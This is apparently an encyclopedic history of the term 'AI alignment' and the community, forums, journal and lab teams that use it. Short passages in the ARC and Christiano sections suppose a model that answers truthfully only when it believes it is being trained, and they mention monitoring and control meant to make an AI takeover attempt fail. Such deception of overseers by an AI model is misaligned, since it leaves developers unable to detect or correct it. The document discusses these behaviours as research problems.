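# "Alignment" as the name of a research field and a community

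## How "AI alignment" came to name a field

AI alignment is a field of research that aims to make advanced artificial intelligence (AI) produce good outcomes. In narrower senses, "alignment" means making an AI system's goals or behaviour match what people intend. The field grew up around a few institutes, AI companies and online forums whose members thought that machines more capable than people might cause human extinction. It took its present name between about 2014 and 2018. Before that, the same people called it "Friendly AI", "the control problem" or "AI safety", and the last two names are still in use.

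Academic writers now treat "alignment" as an established term. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of research on AI and human extinction, defines a system as aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular person, an institution or humanity as a whole. The people who introduced the term never agreed on its meaning. Some used it for an AI's motives, some for the results of running the AI, and some came to use it for the group of people who worried about either.

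### From "Friendly AI" to "alignment"

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It set out to build a safe advanced AI and only later turned to the dangers of anyone building advanced AI. Yudkowsky called safe AI "Friendly", which Burden et al. summarise as taking actions that are on the whole beneficial to humanity. In 2001 he also defined Friendly AI as the field that studies how to get AI systems capable of real-world planning to act in ways that benefit people and do not harm them. This definition concerned how the machine acts and did not require it to feel friendly.

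According to Rob Bensinger of MIRI, the institute had always intended "Friendly AI research" to cover the whole technical problem of making powerful systems safe and possible to aim. But the stress on friendliness made it sound as if the problem were only "value loading", or getting good values into the machine, so MIRI wanted a word with less content. Bensinger gave this explanation in a discussion under *Paul Christiano named as US AI Safety Institute Head of AI Safety*, a news item posted in April 2024 on LessWrong, the forum where much of this community talks (Burget, 2024).

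MIRI found a new name for the field with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. According to an account from MIRI's side, both were looking for a replacement in 2014, and both disliked "the control problem", the phrase Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom used in his book *Superintelligence* that year. Russell proposed "the alignment problem" in conversation, and MIRI liked it.

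The dates fit this story closely. Bensinger went back to MIRI's drafts of a new research agenda and found that they still had "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 but had "aligned AI" by 20 November. Russell used the phrase "value alignment problem" in an essay published that November, according to a forum answer to *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* by the researcher who writes as davidad. MIRI released its agenda in December as *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, and the Internet Archive holds a copy from 3 January 2015. It is less certain that Russell coined the phrase. Davidad found "value alignment" in a rarely cited 2002 conference paper by Shapiro and Shachter, but could not tell whether Russell had taken it from there.

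Within about a month, Russell and MIRI were using the same word, but they meant different things by it. Russell had understood friendliness to concern the AI's goals, meaning that the AI should aim for good things and defer to humans about what those are. MIRI also counted limiting an AI's abilities as part of the problem, along with "boxing" it, which means running it in a sealed environment from which it cannot affect the world. MIRI reasoned that researchers seeking a good outcome should be free to use any technique that achieves it, and that a field defined by the machine's goals might neglect a useful technique because it did not fit the definition. Bensinger concluded that MIRI failed to coordinate with Russell, and that the result was "a messy patchwork of different definitions".

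One side wrote these recollections years later. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, skimmed the longer account and said it did not quite match his memory. MIRI's usage also shifted. The 2014 agenda called a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals", which sounds much like Russell. By July 2016 MIRI used the word as shorthand for "aligned with the interests of the operators", and in practice its meaning drifted towards "aimable". The institute's favourite test case became an AI that can make two strawberries identical down to the cell without causing anything strange or disruptive. Passing this test would be little evidence that the AI had good values.

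Russell soon stopped using the word "alignment" and wrote instead about "robustly beneficial" and then "provably beneficial" AI. His 2019 book has "the problem of control" in its subtitle. Davidad concluded that almost every current use of "AI alignment" comes at least partly from MIRI.

### The broad definition

MIRI's founder, Yudkowsky (2015), explained what he meant by the name most fully in *AI alignment*, an entry on Arbital, a now defunct website for explanatory articles. He used the term for the whole study of how to build advanced AI systems "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world", and added that "advanced" and "good" were placeholders for complicated ideas still under debate. He intended the name to include questions that have nothing to do with a machine's goals, such as how fast an AI might gain in ability once it passes certain thresholds. He treated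 Russell's "value alignment problem" as the main subproblem.

Yudkowsky said "alignment" should suggest pointing an AI in a particular direction, as one has to point a rocket after building it. He turned down "control problem" because it can sound adversarial, as though the rocket were already headed the wrong way and its builders had to wrestle with it. He objected to "AI safety" because it makes good outcomes sound like an extra. Engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for bridges that stay up, since staying up is part of what building a bridge means. Yudkowsky argued that getting an advanced AI to do good is likewise part of building it, rather than a separate step afterward.

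Most readers who hear of a rocket being aimed will think of what the AI is trying to achieve, but the definition is not limited to the AI's goals. MIRI had dropped "Friendly" because people took it to be about the machine's values, and the rocket image that came with the new name made it easy for them to make the same mistake again.

### Christiano's narrower sense

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, did more than anyone else to make the narrow reading standard. He had called his subject "AI control", after Bostrom, and used "the alignment problem" for the problem of building systems that share human values. In 2017, in an email thread with several people from MIRI, Bensinger suggested that he adopt "AI alignment" instead. As Christiano remembers it, the term was to refer to what Bostrom calls the second principal-agent problem. A principal-agent problem is the difficulty of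 getting someone who acts on your behalf to serve your interests and not their own. In Bostrom's second one, the developers are the principal and the AI is the agent. Christiano took this to be about the AI's motives, but later thought he had probably misunderstood Bensinger.

Christiano published his definition on 7 April 2018. An AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". In his example, A buys apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges. Christiano calls A aligned because it was trying to do what H wants and was mistaken only about what that was. Knowing more about H would make A a better assistant without making it more aligned.

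Christiano deliberately left a great deal out of the definition. An aligned AI may still misunderstand an instruction, miss a bad side effect, make moral errors, or build a second AI that is not aligned. The definition also excludes the question of which goals are right, as well as boxing, since a hostile machine in a secure box is still not trying to help. Christiano wanted a term for the one part of the wider problem he thought most urgent and most likely to need its own techniques. He admitted that the definition was "extremely imprecise". Nobody knows quite what it means for a machine to try, and he thought "what H wants" was even harder to pin down.

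Rohin Shah, another researcher, gave what is probably the best argument for dividing the problem there. He split the task of building an AI that does what people want into motivation and competence. A system with the right motives may still make mistakes, but its mistakes seem much less likely to kill everyone than the successes of a system with the wrong motives. Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in these debates, thought the division useful but did not accept that it separates urgent problems from less urgent ones. Helping people understand their own values and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs both count as competence in Shah's division, and Dai considered both crucial. Dai complained that using "alignment" in Christiano's sense felt like agreeing to Christiano's priorities.

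Barnett (2024), in *Clarifying two uses of "alignment"*, found a different gap in Christiano's definition. It covers both an AI that tries to do what H wants because it shares H's values and one that does so because H pays it, although one would expect the two to behave differently if H stopped paying.

The two senses eventually got separate names. Christiano's is called "intent alignment", and the broad one, in which an AI is aligned if running it leads to good results, is called "outcome alignment". When Daniel Filan asked Christiano what alignment was on the podcast AXRP in December 2021, Christiano began to define "alignment" and then corrected himself to "intent alignment".

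The labels matter because a machine can have either property without the other. A machine that faithfully serves a murderous operator is intent aligned, and the results are terrible. A machine that would like to be rid of its makers may still produce good results if they confine it well enough to get useful work from it. One participant in the 2024 thread thought it odd to call that second machine aligned when it might "desperately crave murdering all of us in its heart". Bensinger replied that plenty of political alliances look like that. He would count making an AI too socially inept to think of deceiving its operators as alignment research. He would not necessarily count working out how to cut its computers off from the network, although such confinement, known as boxing, had been part of MIRI's idea of the problem from the start.

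### A name for a community

On 8 February 2023 David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher then at the University of Cambridge, posted a short note on terminology which argued that people were treating "AI alignment" and "AI existential safety" as the same thing. The second term means work on preventing AI from causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Krueger distinguished three uses of "alignment":

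1. getting AI systems to do what we want;
2. getting AI systems to *try* to do what we want;
3. a new brand name for AI existential safety, and for the community of people trying to reduce the chance of extinction.

Krueger wanted to reserve "alignment" for the second use, Christiano's. The first is so broad that an outsider can fairly ask whether it covers most AI research. The third implies that aligning an AI's intentions is the only way to prevent a catastrophe, and Krueger gave several reasons to doubt that. A modest improvement in alignment might mainly make AI more useful and so increase demand for it. Even perfect intent alignment would not guarantee safety, since the world might end within hours if everyone woke up a million times smarter tomorrow. Regulation, international coordination, and technical methods that check a system rather than shape its motives also reduce the danger.

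In the first two senses, an alignment researcher is anyone who works on the topic. In the third, the term also implies who a person associates with and what they fear. Someone who studies AI treaties to prevent extinction could then belong to "alignment", while an engineer who spends every day getting a chatbot to follow instructions might not, although the engineer's work is much closer to Christiano's definition. The name was used to identify a group of people quite early. *The tree of AI alignment on Arbital*, an index of the old site, lists an entry on who was working full-time in "value alignment theory".

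Outsiders notice the boundary, and some resent it. Krueger remarked that most machine-learning researchers see themselves as doing either engineering or science, and find it "annoying and ridiculous" when this community acts as though nobody else cares whether systems work as intended. Insiders do not always agree on where the boundary is. In the 2024 thread, one participant used "alignment research" more or less as a synonym for "AI safety research", and included the work of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models' capabilities. Another used the term only for research that makes models aligned, which excluded both METR and Redwood Research, a group that develops safeguards against models that may not be aligned.

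### Which meaning came first

Krueger's note set off an argument about the term's history. Dai argued that the broad meaning was the original one and that nobody should now redefine the word, least of all on a site called the AI Alignment Forum, which had opened in 2018. Dai's main evidence was the Arbital entry. Dai also cited a funding notice, *AI alignment topics*, in which Christiano himself had explained the term as "building AI systems which robustly advance human interests". Dai thought the confusion began when Christiano, probably without meaning to, gave a second, narrower meaning to a word already in use.

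Christiano answered that the broad definition was "extremely bad". Very many people believe their work helps AI produce good outcomes, so very many would count as doing alignment. The definition would cover AI ethics, the study of social harms such as bias, if that research improves how future systems turn out, and work on making AI more capable, if greater capability makes a good outcome more likely. It would even extend beyond safety, since getting more benefit out of an AI is also a better outcome. Christiano wrote that he had never taken the Arbital wording seriously as a definition and had thought it was loose speech. Anyone who did adopt it could not reasonably complain when "alignment" came to mean anything at all.

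He also disputed the history. MIRI's 2014 agenda used "aligned" to describe a system's goals, a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2016 was entirely about giving agents the right goals, and nearly every problem people discussed under the heading fitted the narrow sense. He first said that the Arbital entry was written long after these other uses, but later corrected this mistake. He had been misled because Arbital showed no dates and the Internet Archive had not indexed the entry until late 2017. He accepted that the entry was evidence of an early and very broad usage, but not that the word had "clearly" had a broader meaning at the time.

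The surviving copy of Yudkowsky's Arbital entry gives 26 March 2015 as its creation date and 27 January 2017 as the date of its last update. Dai could not find the original version to check what it said, and had only a screenshot of an edit from January 2017, which already included the broad definition. The date on which Christiano's blog took the name "AI Alignment" is also uncertain. Davidad put it between 2016 and 2018, and a participant in the 2023 argument said that nobody had registered ai-alignment.com before 2017, which agrees with Christiano's memory of changing his vocabulary that year. If both are right, Yudkowsky created the entry nearly two years or more before the blog took its new name. But nothing dated before January 2017 shows the broad definition, so Yudkowsky's entry may have included it only shortly before the blog was renamed.

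Knowing which usage came first does not settle much, because the two sides cited different kinds of evidence. The 2014 agenda explains the adjective "aligned" as applied to a machine, which is naturally read in the narrow sense. The Arbital entry explains the name of a field, and a field usually covers more than the property it is named after. Both usages existed within the same institute almost from the beginning.

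Krueger doubted that the history was worth debating but did have a view of the third use. In Krueger's view, people in the community had said "AI safety" but meant existential safety all along. The milder phrase won some mainstream acceptance, others began to use it for other things, and the community needed a new word. One commenter thought that this was not a rebranding, since "alignment" had meant existential safety from the start. Krueger came closer to that position in the 2026 essay *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, writing that the term was invented to name the hard technical problem of existential safety.

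Dai later wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum about apparently having lost the argument for the broad definition. Dai had favored it partly because of the term's history, and partly in the hope that a broad name would remind AI companies that their obligations go beyond making AI do what people want.

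## The Alignment Forum, the AI Alignment Podcast and the Alignment Journal

The Alignment Forum, where Dai and Christiano argued about the word "alignment", replaced a site with a narrower name. From about 2015, according to the EA Forum's short history of the newer site, researchers used the Agent Foundations Forum, which MIRI had built. "Agent foundations" is MIRI's name for mathematical work on what an ideal reasoner is and how it should make decisions. On 10 July 2018 Raymond Arnold, a LessWrong developer, announced a closed test of the Alignment Forum.

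Arnold explained in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* that the old site was hard to maintain and hard for new researchers to join. Its subject, agent foundations, had also become too narrow. This was only one approach to alignment, and Arnold thought the people taking it needed to be in touch with those taking others. "Alignment" could cover MIRI's theorists as well as the people training neural networks at OpenAI and DeepMind, who had little reason to join a forum for agent foundations. Arnold used the word loosely, calling the old site a place for discussing "AI safety" and the new one a place for alignment, as if these were the same problem.

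The site opened as the AI Alignment Forum on 29 October 2018. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, Oliver Habryka wrote that it would bring together the existing technical discussion and that the old forum would close within weeks. The new name covered a range of subjects, as the introductory series that started at the launch show. Two MIRI researchers wrote one on agents that are part of the world they reason about, and Rohin Shah compiled another on how a machine might learn what people want.

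### Who counted as an alignment researcher

When the Forum opened, its builders estimated that 50 to 100 people worked in the field. They gave the same figure for the Forum's membership, so they saw its members and the field's researchers as nearly the same group. They named the institutions that supported these researchers: MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. They planned to find a moderator at each of MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and Russell's center to invite new members, because people inside those organisations would know the field better than web developers did.

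Only members could post and comment on the Forum directly. Their posts and comments also appeared automatically on LessWrong, where anyone could reply, and a member who liked an outsider's post on LessWrong could promote it to the Forum. Each site had its own "karma", a reputation score based on readers' votes. LessWrong displayed both scores, while the Forum displayed only the score from its own members, which Arnold expected to be a better guide to what technical researchers thought. If members often promoted and voted for someone's work, the system recommended that person to the moderators as a candidate for membership.

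A newcomer could therefore take part through LessWrong, but with a visibly lower rank. One LessWrong user complained of "explicit status stratification" and asked the developers to at least hide it.

In practice, admission depended a good deal on being known, which may work in a field where most people have met but doesn't much help a stranger. A moderator explained in *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum* that for a while nobody had paid active attention to adding members. The usual ways to join were to write comments that earned promotion, to go to an event whose attendees were thought to deserve membership, or to be "someone whose name I recognize" for good work on alignment.

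One researcher wrote *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership* after applying three times and reaching the site's team only through a personal connection. Getting a safety paper into an AI conference had been easier. The Forum carried a review of interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside AI models) that the researcher had co-written, but the researcher could not answer comments on it there. The researcher worried that the Forum would look like an "old boys' club", and that academics would take AI safety less seriously once they learned that the way in was through a website about rationality.

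A member of the site's team apologised and blamed a bug for the trouble with comments, but defended the system. The team member said that members were more like curators than authors, since each could promote other people's work, and that most people with posts on the Forum were not members. Before the launch, according to the reply, nearly every researcher the team consulted had said they would not take part in an open forum, because open forums are usually bad. The team member added that closed discussion is normal in academia, and that this field holds far more of its discussion in public than most.

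This answer is fair on who may read the discussion but weaker on who may join it. As the researcher replied, anyone can in principle get a paper accepted at a conference, and an author who submits one will get a decision. The Forum did not offer this at the time, and the team argued against a submission queue because queues take up moderators' time and leave authors waiting without a response.

The Alignment Forum added a submission queue anyway in August 2021. According to *Welcome & FAQ!*, the team's guide from that year, outsiders could now submit work directly and would get an answer within three days, with at least a sentence of explanation for any rejection. The post would appear on LessWrong in the meantime, which dealt with the objection about waiting.

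The guide gave the membership as 50 to 100, the same as in 2018, although several hundred researchers had by then contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments. The membership had roughly matched the field at the start but was now a small group within it. The team's answer to people who worked on alignment professionally and wondered whether they should be members was "Maybe but not definitely!", because membership required more than doing that work, even very well.

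### What the first members wanted to read

During the test period, 34 of the people invited to the Forum answered a survey about its contents. Assuming they saw one post a day, they rated how often they would want each kind, from 1 (once a year) to 5 (a third of all posts).

| Kind of post | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| New theoretical alignment research, typical of MIRI or Russell's center | 4.4 |
| New machine-learning alignment research, typical of OpenAI's or DeepMind's safety teams | 4.2 |
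| Informal discussion of research methods, assumptions and agendas | 4.1 |
| Clearer explanations or summaries of earlier alignment research | 3.7 |
| Formal discussion of interesting topics with a doubtful link to alignment | 3.5 |
| Informal discussion of basic questions about advanced AI | 3.3 |
| Typical forecasting of advanced AI | 2.2 |
| Interesting technical ideas that clearly have nothing to do with alignment | 2.2 |

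These readers were almost equally interested in theory and machine learning, which suggests that Arnold was right to want a name that covered both. They were no more interested in forecasting than in ideas unconnected to alignment. Yudkowsky had explicitly included one forecasting question in the field, how fast an AI might gain in ability, so the readers' interests seem narrower than the definition on Arbital.

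The low score for forecasting should be read with care, because the question covered only forecasting that was not "obviously unusually relevant" to alignment. That excluded the forecasts these readers were most likely to care about. What people want to read also differs from what they think belongs to a field. Tastes may have changed, too. By 2021 the team's list of the Forum's most highly rated posts included *Are we in an AI overhang?*, about whether companies could suddenly build far larger models than before.

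### Proposals to rename the Forum

A commenter on Krueger's 2023 note on terminology suggested naming the Forum after what they saw as its real subject, technical work to keep AI from killing everyone. The commenter knew of no short phrase for this. "AI existential safety" tends to get shortened to "AI safety", which many people associate with self-driving cars. If someone found a good phrase, the commenter would rename the site to some pronounceable version of "The Technical Research for AIdontkilleveryoneism Forum". The site would still publish alignment research, but only if it was relevant to human survival.

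The commenter thought this had always been the intended subject, and what the builders wrote mostly supports that. In 2018 they said their first priority was to avert catastrophe from "unaligned" AI. But "unaligned" excludes a catastrophe in which an obedient AI helps someone kill a great many people, and the proposed name would cover it.

When the Forum launched, its team wanted a single online hub for all ideas in the field, and in 2021 they hoped it would serve as the field's "archive and library". A team member later wrote that they had never meant it to be the central place for all discussion of alignment. They had only wanted some public place for the subject, at a time when basically everyone involved had read "the sequences", Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning. The team member now wished that people in the much larger field had another forum to go to, and expected to rename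 this one, start a broader one beside it, or close it.

The Forum was still running under its old name in 2026. Its guide, headed *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, still puts the membership at 50 to 100 and reports the 2018 survey of 34 people. Readers had complained in the comments that the recommended reading was out of date and had nothing on interpretability, by then a large part of alignment research.

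Usage is easier to track for LessWrong, which carries every Forum post and many others. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs both sites, reported in December 2025 that LessWrong had almost twice as many users that year as in previous years, and about 65% more activity. New submissions had more than tripled, and many of them broke the site's rules on AI-generated text. This makes a filtered site more useful to researchers, whatever they think of the filter. A year earlier, Eli Rose, a grant-maker at Open Philanthropy, wrote that LessWrong and the Forum together were the main place on the public internet for in-depth discussion of subjects such as "AI safety research agendas".

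### The AI Alignment Podcast

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangers from AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology, used the name much more loosely in the same years. Its AI Alignment Podcast, hosted by Lucas Perry, ran for 29 episodes between 2018 and 2020. The institute said the series covered the alignment problem across many domains because alignment is "fundamentally interdisciplinary".

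Christiano's definition of alignment deliberately leaves out the question of which goals are right, but Perry's podcast treated that question as part of the subject, along with international politics. Any Forum member would have called some of Perry's guests alignment researchers. Dylan Hadfield-Menell explained how a machine might infer human preferences from behaviour, and Geoffrey Irving described training AI systems by having them debate each other. But Perry also invited the philosopher William MacAskill to discuss how to act when unsure which moral theory is true, Brian Tomasik and David Pearce to discuss suffering, and Jeffrey Ding to discuss China's ambitions in AI.

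A podcast can be this broad because it has guests instead of members, so nobody had to decide whether MacAskill or Ding was an alignment researcher before inviting them. The institute has not made another series under the name. Its archive lists 103 episodes under AI, most of them from other series, chiefly its general podcast.

### The Alignment Journal

In 2018, the Forum's builders considered founding a journal but decided against it. They wrote that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a journal or a conference, but that researchers on an online forum could review each other's work much faster and more comprehensively. In 2026, people from the same community founded a journal, partly because they thought forums were fast but had not provided the expected review.

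When the founders of the Alignment Journal set out their plans, they said that work appears on the Alignment Forum immediately, but that experts seldom read more than the few most popular papers in depth. They added that universities do not count such reading as peer review, so the experts get little for their time. The founders also criticized traditional journals for being slow and often lacking expertise in the alignment literature, and machine-learning conferences for putting too much weight on short-term gains in what AI can do.

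Their remedy is to pay reviewers. Under one proposed schedule, a standard review of a 20-page paper would earn $600 if it arrived a week early. For each accepted paper, one reviewer also writes a public summary that covers the paper's strengths, its weaknesses and the readers it would suit.

Once people become members of the Forum, they can post what they like without review, whereas the Journal's editors judge each paper separately. Researchers can volunteer to review papers that interest them. At first the editors took papers by invitation only, but on 22 October 2026 MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that submissions were open. One paper already under review is about whether people can safely let AI agents approve the actions of other AI agents when the approvers may also be misaligned.

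The Alignment Journal's scope matters more because submission is open. Its editors ask for a claim whose importance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark", such as a theorem, a proof that something is impossible, or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". Experiments are welcome if they test such a claim, and so are rigorous studies of misalignment in the most advanced systems. A paper must be correct and must improve our understanding of intelligent systems. It should also be "the most valuable thing to read now for at least some alignment researchers". To apply this last test, an editor has to know who belongs to the community of alignment researchers and what they need.

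The editors expect to reject many kinds of paper without review, including benchmarks and datasets, tests of a model's abilities or tendencies that offer no theoretical advance, and reports of what someone found inside a model that make no formal claim about what such findings can establish. Much of what AI companies publish about the safety of their models would probably be rejected on these grounds, however useful it is in practice. For now the editors are also unlikely to review work on AI's ethics, governance or effects on society, although the first announcement had asked for reviewers with expertise in governance. Christiano had complained that the broad definition of alignment would let in AI ethics, which the Journal leaves out by an editorial rule that the editors say they may change. They do welcome moral philosophy, which Perry's podcast covered along with politics.

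Eight senior editors decide these matters, and some come from well outside the group the Forum served in 2018. Vanessa Kosoy, a former MIRI researcher, and Daniel Murfet, a mathematician, list Alignment Forum profiles in their biographies, but Andrew Saxe, a theoretical neuroscientist in London, and Benjamin Van Roy, a professor of engineering at Stanford, do not. Christiano is one of seven advisers. Two of Perry's former guests also have posts at the Journal, Hadfield-Menell as a senior editor and Irving as an adviser. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund paid for the Journal's first year.

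The managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, acknowledged when they first announced the Journal that people disagree about the label. One reader asked why they had chosen it, since to this reader "alignment" meant the fairly specific task of giving an AI human values, and the Journal seemed to be about theoretical AI safety in general. The reader's own research included studying which AI systems are harmless for other reasons, such as not pursuing goals without restraint. Another reader thought the announcement sounded as though it had been written for LessWrong, and listed phrases such as "counterfactually positive impact". The reply was that the founders just tended to talk this way and would try to sound more conventional.

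The scope that the Alignment Journal's editors published later does not answer the first reader's question. Its first sentence gives the aim as designing a superintelligent AI "that is aligned with human values", and its second refers to understanding, predicting and steering AI systems. On the journal's homepage, the editors describe their subject only in the second way.

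## The Alignment Research Center and the alignment teams of AI labs

The editors of the Alignment Journal decide what counts as alignment one paper at a time. An employer that uses the word in its name or in a job title also has to decide what its staff will work on. Employers have made different choices, and OpenAI has changed its own several times.

### The Alignment Research Center

Paul Christiano left OpenAI at the end of January 2021. On 27 April, in *Announcing the alignment research center* (2021), he introduced the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit "focused on intent alignment research", his own narrow sense of "alignment". He was then its only researcher. He planned to build a small team working on theory, and later to help AI companies adopt any resulting methods.

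The Alignment Research Center (ARC) still explains "alignment" in this sense on its website. There, ARC describes how hard it is to know or control what a machine-learning system is "trying" to do, and gives the goal of intent alignment as training such systems to be helpful and honest. On the same page, ARC states its mission more broadly, as aligning future systems "with human interests", nearly the wording MIRI chose for the title of its 2014 agenda.

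ARC's researchers reject an algorithm if they can think of any plausible story in which it eventually fails. This lets them rule out most ideas without building anything, though they admit they may miss methods that depend on how real models happen to be structured.

From 2022 Beth Barnes led a group at ARC that tested whether existing AI models had dangerous abilities. This work fitted the name "alignment" less well than ARC's other research, because such tests are useful whether or not a model is trying to help and so fall outside Christiano's definition. In December 2023 the group became an independent nonprofit called METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. People on LessWrong still disagreed in 2024 about whether METR did alignment research, perhaps partly because it had started inside an organisation with "alignment" in its name.

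Christiano later worked for the US government on AI testing and standards, and returned to ARC in 2026 as executive director. He now describes ARC as "a nonprofit developing methods for white-box analysis of neural networks". White-box analysis means predicting what a network will do from its internal workings, whereas a black-box test only runs the network and records the output. People normally estimate how often a network gives a certain kind of answer by running it on many random inputs and counting. ARC's researchers want to calculate this frequency from the network's structure, and to do so more accurately than sampling would with the same amount of computing. With the company AIcrowd, ARC has set up a public contest to improve such estimates for simple networks with random weights.

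The connection between this and alignment is indirect. Suppose a model tells the truth only when it believes it is being trained. Developers who see only its answers during training cannot tell it from an honest model. If they knew why it gave true answers, they could predict when it would stop. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes ARC's work obsolete.

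Christiano's use of the word has become looser. In 2018 he excluded "boxing" from alignment. In 2026 he sorted most current alignment research into three categories, one of which included monitoring and control mechanisms that would make an AI's takeover attempt fail. Elsewhere in the same essay he treated "alignment and control" as two things, so he may have used "alignment research" only as a convenient heading.

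### OpenAI's first alignment team and InstructGPT

Before founding ARC, Christiano ran what he now calls OpenAI's "language model alignment team". At the end of 2020, OpenAI's main group for alignment work other than interpretability was called Reflection and had seven members. OpenAI later renamed it Alignment.

Some OpenAI staff left around that time to found Anthropic, partly because of disagreements about safety. By a later count, four of the seven were still at OpenAI and none were at Anthropic. Many people who had joined OpenAI because they cared about safety worked in other roles, including engineering, so the alignment team never included all of them.

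In January 2022 OpenAI announced InstructGPT, which did much to change what outsiders understood by "alignment". OpenAI's customers were then paying to use GPT-3, which had learned to continue text from the internet. *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"* (Kahn, 2022) reports that a customer who asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might get back a request to explain climate change to a six-year-old. GPT-3 also made things up and sometimes produced racist or violent text. OpenAI presented all of these failures as alignment problems.

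Its remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs:

1. People wrote a few tens of thousands of answers to the kinds of prompts customers used, and the model learned to imitate them.
2. The model then gave two answers to the same prompt, and a reviewer picked the better one.
3. OpenAI used these choices to train a system that predicts which answer a person would prefer, and rewarded the model for answers that scored well.

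Reviewers and trial customers much preferred the new model, and OpenAI made it the default.

Kahn told his readers that alignment means making sure an AI system "does what humans want it to do". This is the first and broadest of the three uses that Krueger later listed, and it describes something customers can notice and will pay for. Christiano's definition would have covered only part of the achievement. GPT-3 was not trying to answer the question about the moon landing, so teaching it to answer counts as alignment, but correcting the mistakes it makes when it does try does not.

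Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, told Kahn that InstructGPT followed instructions so well that someone could easily teach it to be more racist or sexist. This was a mild, commercial example of how a bad operator could misuse an aligned machine.

Some in the alignment community did not accept that this was alignment research. In a 2022 forum discussion, one participant said that 30 people at OpenAI were doing alignment research, counting those who worked on InstructGPT and on WebGPT, a model that answers questions by searching the web. Another guessed that OpenAI had the equivalent of about ten people working full-time on safety, because they thought it fairly clear that OpenAI was building both systems mainly to make its models more capable. A third thought this uncharitable, since several of InstructGPT's authors were known to care a good deal about safety.

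Each side had a point, because the second participant was talking about what the research was for and the third about the researchers' motives. A model that does what customers ask is both better aligned, in the sense Kahn reported, and a better product.

### Superalignment

In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike told Filan that the way ChatGPT "is aligned today" is largely RLHF. He also shared the common view that RLHF would not work for much more capable systems, because people would have to understand in detail what the systems were doing. "Alignment" had come to mean both a method that OpenAI used on its products and an unsolved problem.

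OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023, gave the name "superalignment" to the unsolved problem of ensuring that AI systems much smarter than humans "follow human intent". Leike, OpenAI's Head of Alignment, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, led the new Superalignment team, which included researchers from the existing alignment team.

The team had four years to solve the core technical problems. It planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a person, check that this AI was aligned, and then have it do most of the remaining work. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

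OpenAI kept this team separate from its work on the safety of current models and on misuse, bias, disinformation and economic disruption. Under this division, alignment concerned future machines and safety concerned present ones. But OpenAI also used the term "alignment techniques" for the methods it was still using on ChatGPT, which it said would not scale.

OpenAI also recruited from outside the alignment community, telling successful machine-learning researchers who had never worked on alignment that "this is your time to make the switch!" It was offering the job title to people without the prior alignment work that earned membership in the Alignment Forum.

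The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote that he had been "head of alignment, superalignment lead, and executive", as quoted in Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. That month Fortune (2024) reported that the team had never received anything close to the computing power it was promised, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. One of them said that nobody had told the team whether the promised 20% meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the last year. In August another Fortune article (2024) listed eight more researchers who had left OpenAI, including co-founder John Schulman.

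### Mission Alignment and OpenAI's present teams

On 25 September 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam. Its task was to promote the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental tasks as well as people, benefits all of humanity. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, OpenAI disbanded the team in early 2026 and moved its seven employees to other teams. Achiam became "chief futurist".

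TechCrunch, as quoted on Ftrain, reported that OpenAI's mission alignment team was to communicate the company's mission to employees as well as to the public. Managers use "alignment" in this sense when they want a whole company to work toward the same goal. The name was bound to confuse people, since OpenAI had just lost its Superalignment team, and press accounts of the mission alignment team's closure disagreed about its purpose. Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as 'Chief Futurist'*, linked that purpose to OpenAI's AI models.

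OpenAI still has a research group called Alignment, with at least two teams. OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment Science* describes one as studying "the science of intent alignment". The team trains models to understand what users are asking for, act on it within safety limits, check their own work and report its faults honestly. One of its projects trains models to follow an answer with a "confession", a report of where the answer fell short. The advertised salary is $250,000 to $445,000, plus shares.

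The phrase "intent alignment" comes from Christiano, but OpenAI uses it more broadly. He left out how well an assistant knows its operator's wishes, whereas OpenAI makes understanding the user, who is now usually a customer, the first part of the job. It also lists hallucination, in which a model states falsehoods as facts, among the failures to study.

The second team, described in OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Oversight*, works on ways to supervise and restrain AI agents, including a system that monitors Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Christiano excluded much of this work from alignment in 2018 but included it in 2026.

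On 1 December 2025 OpenAI also started an Alignment Research Blog, for work too early or too narrow for a full paper. In the first post, *Hello World*, the company named Alignment and Safety Systems as separate teams but described alignment and safety research as "the shared work of many teams". It said it researches how to develop increasingly capable AI safely, in particular AI that can improve itself.

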